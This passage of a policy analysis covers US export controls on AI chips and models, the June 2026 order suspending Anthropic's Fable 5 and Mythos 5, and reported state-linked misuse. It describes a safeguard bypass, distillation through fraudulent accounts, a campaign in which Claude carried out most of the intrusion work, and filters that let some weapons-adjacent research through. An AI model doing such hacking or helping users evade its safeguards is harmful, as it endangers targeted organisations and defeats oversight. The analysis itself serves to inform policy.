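Nothing immediately replaced the three groups. BIS went back to enforcing the older chip controls, which covered China from October 2022 and many more countries from October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* counts 43 countries under the 2023 version, which applied to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Companies with a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau also needed a licence wherever they operated.

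D:4 is the missile group, so here officials did use a weapons list to restrict AI chips. These restrictions distinguished between Pakistan, India and Israel, which the diffusion rule had treated alike. Pakistan needed a licence because it is in D:4. India did not, because it is in none of the three groups. Israel is in D:4, but BIS exempted countries on certain lists of favoured trading partners, and Israel is on one of them.

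However, the stated purpose was mostly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining restricted chips through third countries. BIS had seen them do this, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), so it extended the controls to places such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It did not use groups D:2 (nuclear) or D:3 (chemical and biological). The missile list seems to have been a convenient way to cover the Middle East.

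A policy statement that BIS issued alongside the May 2025 announcement tied weapons to a country list much more directly. BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for customers based in China or another arms-embargoed country creates a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate before going ahead. BIS also said that a foreign company that trains a model for these customers could be added to the Entity List if the model could support such uses.

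This red flag is the best evidence in the US chip rules for the claim that country lists identify dangerous weapons programs. BIS treated a home country on the arms-embargo list as a reason to suspect a customer of weapons work. A Haitian customer would raise the flag and a Pakistani one would not, although an exporter who knew that the Pakistani customer was working on weapons would still need a licence. But BIS presented the flag as a reason to ask questions, and did not claim that every embargoed country had a weapons program.

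BIS then relaxed its policy towards China, the country it worried about most. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published exactly a year after the diffusion rule, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The most advanced chips remained off limits. Models had become more capable during that year, so a policy based on the danger of AI-assisted weapons would more likely have become stricter.

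### The chip rule of November 2026

The November rule returned to the problem Patel had described, of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant change of policy, because BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

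The law firm also doubts that the legal authority for the change is settled. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that officials once thought they needed such a law. The bill had passed only the House, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The control still applies to chips after they leave the exporter. National Law Review explains that a data centre may need permission if it starts serving a restricted customer years after it bought its equipment. The centre must also know who owns its customers, and if it won't share enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag. Centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule does not ban this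 business outright.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule extends beyond the data centre's direct customer to companies for which that customer trains or provides models. This might affect API access, which the diffusion rule did not restrict. If the computing power behind Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to Chinese companies exceeded the limit, the new rule could plausibly cover those sales. That would depend on how BIS counts computing power that many customers share.

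BIS also created a new group of five countries that it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporting most advanced chips to them now requires a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the shipment. None of the five is in D:5 or in any of the Commerce Department's three weapons groups. Officials chose them because chips might pass through them to China, or because Chinese companies might use the chips there.

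Holland & Knight notes that another part of the rule treats Israel worse than most of Europe. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for a simplified status open to designers from many allied countries and Taiwan, so they face disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. This restriction applies to making chips, and Israeli companies can still buy them on better terms than Malaysian companies can.

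Supporters of the November rule framed it as part of the rivalry with China. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said it would help protect America's lead in the AI race and keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS said the rule aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Moolenaar and BIS may also have had weapons programs in mind, but the rule's main test is where a company is headquartered.

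By repealing 4E091, BIS removed its only control specifically for model weights. Its general controls on exports for weapons work remained, and they apply to technology as well as goods. But a company in India or Portugal no longer faced a presumption against receiving a frontier model's weights merely because of where it was based. The government had meanwhile used a directive to Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to particular models.

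## The June 2026 order against foreign users and release to approved partners

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to foreigners without a licence from his department.

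Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

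Talks followed almost daily. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick in person, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 organisations, all American, among them large companies and government agencies. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models.

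| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Customers in Anthropic's supported countries | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | Customers in Anthropic's supported countries | Approved US institutions. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing other partners with the government |

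### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the dispute began when the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version of events, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's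 handling of the matter had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave a Chinese intelligence service nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

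Press reports give some support to each side. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, which fits Sacks's claim that the government asked first. But a person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it.

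Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, but the claim comes from Anthropic, and the center may have taken a different view on 12 June.

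The administration's worry was reasonable even if this bypass was minor. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a small weakness in the safeguards might be a sign of a larger one. Anthropic answered that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses. It argued that if a government recalled a model over every narrow bypass, new releases would stop across the industry.

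Officials may also have had political motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Yet two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request, so hostility to Anthropic probably doesn't fully explain the order.

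### The "is informed" letter

The government didn't publish its order, so the first lawyers to write about it had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that Lutnick had most likely sent an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In such a letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

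Just Security described this as a power over activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. If Lutnick had used it for that purpose, the order would have been the clearest case yet of officials restricting an AI model because of foreign weapons programs.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the text. Just Security was right about the form, but Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence. Under that section, BIS can require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", meaning an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard in certain countries.

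This power and the weapons controls come from the same statute. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), Congress used it to direct the president to control Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. Lutnick could choose among these grounds. Three days earlier, Anthropic had reported in its system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with weapons work, but Lutnick did not mention biology or chemistry in the published passages of his two letters.

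Section 744.22 has its own list of countries. In a March 2025 version, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries in Groups E:1 (supporters of terrorism) and E:2 (unilateral embargo). According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But he required a licence for "any destination worldwide", as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report. He didn't explain what foreign intelligence services might do with the models, or why a risk from a few countries justified restricting all of them.

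The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

An order limited to the listed countries would have changed almost nothing, because Anthropic already refused service to all of them except Cambodia. This may be why Lutnick went further. He presumably did not trust Anthropic's own restrictions to keep those intelligence services away from the models, since otherwise he would have had little reason to send the letter.

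Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties wrote a letter asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process, which they said the act requires before the department can identify such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to formally approve an "is informed" letter.

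### Whether using a model is an export

An export-control letter can require a licence only for an export, and letting someone use Claude is probably not one. A user in Paris types a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have long relied on those opinions. The House seems to have agreed, since it passed the remote-access bill in January 2026.

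To cover foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of controlled technology. A chat with a model may not release any technology. Harvard Law Review points out that a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

The government could answer that a foreign developer with access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner source code, the version programmers write, counts as a deemed export. Giving them object code, the version computers run, is exempt, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled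 release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build or operate a controlled hacking tool might be an export. But a ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was in dispute. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers might help someone develop.

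Export law applies much more clearly to the weights. Controlling them would have affected only people who handle them, chiefly Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that this might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's letter covered both API users and American developers' permanent foreign staff, whom the diffusion rule had left out.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside. Mayer Brown describes the company as a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada. The government lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending.

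### Allies and adversaries under the same ban

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is an organisation incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with some exceptions, such as refugees. A British student in Boston therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5, but a Chinese citizen with permanent residence did not. The order applied equally to an analyst in British intelligence and one in the Chinese army. An American on holiday in Paris may also have needed a licence, because Lutnick's wording covered destinations as well as people.

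The order also differed from Anthropic's ownership rule in how it treated companies. A Chinese company's subsidiary counts as a US organisation if it is incorporated in the United States, so it would not have been a foreign person under the order, although its employees on work visas would have been. Anthropic's rule bars the subsidiary because its parent is Chinese.

Anthropic's usual checks on location and ownership don't reveal a person's citizenship, and the identity checks it had begun in April didn't help it sort millions of accounts on a Friday evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

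Lutnick had in effect chosen to cut off America's allies to deny the models to a few adversaries. CEPA, a Washington research institute that works on relations with Europe, says the decision angered Europeans and hurt people who used the models to protect computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them or any other ally. The order's wording supports him because it treated no country worse than another, but this didn't help any European hospital that lost the model.

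Unlike the supported-country lists, the order distinguished between models by capability. It applied to Anthropic's two newest and strongest models, and foreigners could still use the older ones. The ownership rule, by contrast, covered every Claude model from the start. But Lutnick was worried about hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction, and he may have judged that ability inconsistently. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could do everything shown in the Amazon report and remained on sale to foreigners.

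### Project Glasswing

For two months before the order, Anthropic had been choosing who could use its strongest models. Under Project Glasswing, it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations in early April so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could get models of similar ability. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June.

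On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Many of them run power, water, health or communications systems, and others maintain software that governments and companies around the world depend on. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that in most cases a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

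Anthropic didn't name the countries. The Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, listed 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list from TechCrunch. At least one more country must have been involved, even if Anthropic counted the United States.

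All of the 14 countries except India and Switzerland had been in the favoured group under the diffusion rule. None of the 14 is under a US arms embargo or in any of the Commerce Department's three weapons groups. Anthropic may therefore have avoided countries with suspect weapons programs, or it may simply have chosen countries on good terms with Washington. The second explanation fits more easily, because India and France both have nuclear weapons. Neither fully explains why other friendly countries are missing from the newspaper's list. The stated criterion was an organisation's importance to the world's software, and a small ally may have no company that meets it.

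It isn't clear how much the US government influenced this selection. Anthropic described the choice as its own but said it followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the government. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is a US ally, so the concern was about the company's links to China rather than its home country.

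Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could before then. It also planned to make similar abilities available to the public once its safeguards were strong enough. Most countries left out of Glasswing would therefore get access later, but Anthropic has given no date for admitting China or Russia to any of its services.

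### Approval by the government

The letter of 26 June gave the US government direct control over the choice of partners. Lutnick attached a list, Annex A, of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. A Chinese engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though the German government's cybersecurity agency could not.

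According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He wrote in the letter that Anthropic had made significant progress and put appropriate safeguards in place, but he did not publish criteria for getting onto the list or staying on it.

Before the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Lutnick then announced on X that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment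 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

His use of "approve" was awkward given the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. Under that order, developers could voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had at the same time disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Yet after the export controls ended, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

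OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export-control order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks, and Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

Developers can decline to take part in the executive order's process, but they know what happened to Anthropic. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process.

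Foreign governments had no part in these decisions. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on Washington, and that many foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. Semafor did not name the officials or say what they asked for. Axios reported that some allies were less able to defend their computer systems after the models became unavailable.

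### The case for approval lists, and the objection

An approval list has advantages over a list of countries. It can restrict one dangerous model without restricting others. It also lets the approver examine each organisation, including its security, its owners and what it wants the model for. The approver can reject the South Korean telecommunications company and still admit a South Korean hospital, whereas a country list would treat them the same. The approver can also withdraw access later from any organisation that misuses the model.

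In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees the June events as part of a wider move from controlling weights and chips to controlling who may use a model and for what. He finds this understandable, because the danger comes mostly from how people use a model. But controlling use depends on developers to monitor their customers and judge their intentions, and developers also want to sell to those customers.

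The main objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. Lutnick and Anthropic settled the terms in private, and Lutnick could revise the list without giving a reason. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies rather than rules that apply equally to all companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) similarly describes a government that has no standard way to assess models and relies on emergency export controls and "closed-door pressure". Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

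Secrecy also makes it hard to tell from an approval list whom Washington distrusts. A foreign government whose organisations are missing from Annex A can't tell whether officials distrust it, distrust one of its companies, or dealt with American applicants first. It may look for another supplier in the meantime. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to inferior alternatives and other countries to develop their own.

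This objection is mostly to the secrecy, not to approving users one by one. The government could publish its criteria and still keep the names of approved power companies secret. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use an existing temporary category on the export-control list to publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so that every developer would know in advance which models qualify.

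Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass of a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates the bypass low, and someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring.

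## How far the restrictions keep state-linked users out

People tied to excluded states have repeatedly used American models despite the country blocks. Most of the evidence comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on some of the accounts they close. It is hard to tell how often users get past the blocks, because the companies don't publish how many people they turn away and can't count the users they never notice.

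### The first disclosures

In February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models for routine work, such as translating technical papers, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. The Russian group looked up satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and the North Korean group looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region. OpenAI thought its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what tools without AI offered, and admitted that it could not stop all misuse.

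OpenAI worked with Microsoft to identify the groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes them as "known threat actors", so the attribution presumably drew on Microsoft's earlier tracking of these hackers as well as on what they typed into a chatbot. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest backer, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the attribution is correct.

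Later reports covered other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that covert propaganda campaigns had gained no significant audience through its services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations that appeared to originate in China, one apparently for surveillance and the other for placing Spanish-language anti-American articles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud.

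### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, about two weeks after banning companies controlled from China, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

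A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a person approved the attack, Claude carried it out, tried stolen passwords on other systems, searched databases and sorted the results by their value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

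The hackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and some of the victims.

Anthropic did not explain how it concluded that the Chinese government sponsored the group. It published no internet addresses or malware samples from the operation, named no outside investigator who had confirmed the attribution, and reported no response from Beijing. It acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. The government agencies it informed may have better evidence. But in September 2026, Anthropic called the state sponsorship "suspected", which is weaker than its original wording.

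### The copying of Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic gave for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers at the company |
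| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools to complete long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, write out the reasoning behind them, and write censor-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

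Publicity and bans did not stop the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly switched to another.

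By then, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months. Anthropic also said Moonshot had secretly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and shown them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period.

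Outsiders have been able to check little of this. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the February attributions and that unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same activity, but it did not publish the account data behind its figures. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That supports Anthropic's account, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. A US intelligence advisory later named six Chinese firms, and Beijing rejected the claims.

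None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic concedes that developers routinely distil their own models, so its complaint is about copying someone else's model without permission and through false accounts.

Anthropic did not call distillation a weapons risk when it announced the ownership rule, but it does now. It argues that a copy probably won't keep Claude's filters, and says its own research shows that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with most technical work, but Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in making copying sound dangerous. The companies it named make AI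 models, and it did not accuse any of them of running a weapons program.

### What the users wanted

The table sorts the main disclosed cases by purpose. It uses Anthropic's supported-country list because Anthropic reported most of the cases. Some cases have no established link to a government.

| Purpose | Cases linked to excluded countries | Cases linked to supported countries |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and surveillance | The five hacking groups of 2024, the 2025 espionage campaign, later Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, and a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service | A commercial surveillance platform, apparently Israeli-Singaporean |
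| Influence | Russian state media, Iranian propaganda institutions and apparently Chinese operators | An operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and commercial operations based in France and Turkey |
| Fraud | A North Korean employment scheme and a Chinese network of dating apps | Criminal groups, some of unknown location |
| Copying of models | Seven Chinese AI companies | None |
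| Conventional weapons | Three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen | None |
| Biological research with possible weapons uses | Five cases in countries that Anthropic did not name | None |
| Nuclear weapons | None | None |

Outside evidence supports some of these cases better than it supports the 2025 espionage campaign. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, who investigate Russian operations abroad, gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. They also independently confirmed who was involved. Microsoft had separately described a method of stealing data from hotel guests that Anthropic attributed to Russian spies. Anthropic said it was less sure about other cases. For example, it had only low confidence that the people trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security.

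The weapons cases vary just as much. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a planned ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. By contrast, Anthropic judged that the Russians building software for a swarm of attack drones were freelancers, not a state body, though they claimed government funding.

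Yemen is in D:4, the Commerce Department's missile group, so an official weapons list covers this case. But OpenAI and Google both serve Yemen, so the cell would not have had to get around a country block to use their models.

The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a supported country's government misusing Claude. Anthropic connected the operator to Emirati officials with high confidence. The operator ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic banned the operator's Claude accounts but continued to serve the country.

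### The five biological cases

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases with evidence that customers might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. It said that, as far as it knew, no company had published such evidence before. All the users came from countries Anthropic excludes, and at least four of the projects had some form of state support. Anthropic did not report a chemical weapons program, though two of the five cases involved toxins, which can be used as either chemical or biological weapons.

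Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm or that it had found a weapons program. All five projects were dual-use, meaning the same results could help someone make a medicine or a weapon.

The most worrying case concerned chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. In May, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be done at a military institute, would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The Next Web reported that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone planned to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them connected to military institutions.

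In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the models' help was clerical. The third user drafted an entire grant application in about an hour with the much stronger Opus 5. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed the work because it was aimed at weakening a virus.

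The filters also allowed most of the work in the two toxin cases, one on animal venoms and the other on redesigning toxins for a national research program. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, but these users were experts working on new molecules with mostly medical aims. In the second case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxin vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic banned the users in both cases for breaking its regional rules.

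These two bans are the best evidence so far that a country list can affect a possible state weapons program. Anthropic could not tell from the questions whether the research was harmful, and they contained nothing that would trigger its biological filters. It could close the accounts because of the users' location, without proving what the users intended.

### Why so few cases come from supported countries

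The toxin cases also show a bias in the evidence. If a government laboratory in France or Israel had asked Claude for the same help, the filters would have let the work through, and the laboratory would have broken no regional rule. Anthropic would have had much less reason to investigate or ban the laboratory, and the public would probably never have heard of the case.

Anthropic also examined some countries more closely than others. It searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. Anthropic must have used some list of adversarial states or institutions, but it did not publish one. It also did not report a similar search of government laboratories in supported countries, so readers can't tell whether 35 is a high number.

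OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) presents the company's work against misuse partly as a way to keep AI tools from authoritarian regimes. If investigators concentrate on China, Russia and Iran, they will find more cases linked to those countries. The reports also include only some of the cases investigators found. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report. Its larger data set, which it describes as 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, still includes only users whom its filters or investigators caught.

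Some activity counts as misuse only because of who does it. In one of the Chinese weapons cases, a writer collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and prepared briefings for officials. A government agency with one of Anthropic's contractual exceptions could do similar work as a customer without appearing in a threat report.

The companies report some misuse from friendly countries, as the Emirati case shows. Excluded states may be responsible for more of the serious misuse, but the disclosures don't establish this, because nobody has published a search that applied the same test to laboratories in both groups of countries. The absence of Israeli, Indian or Pakistani biological cases is therefore very weak evidence that those countries have no program of concern, or that such a program would not use Claude.

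### What a block can still do

A country block delays and inconveniences excluded users, but the known delays are short. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days of being banned. The grant application for smallpox-related research took about an hour, so even an account that Anthropic closed the next day would have been open long enough to finish it.

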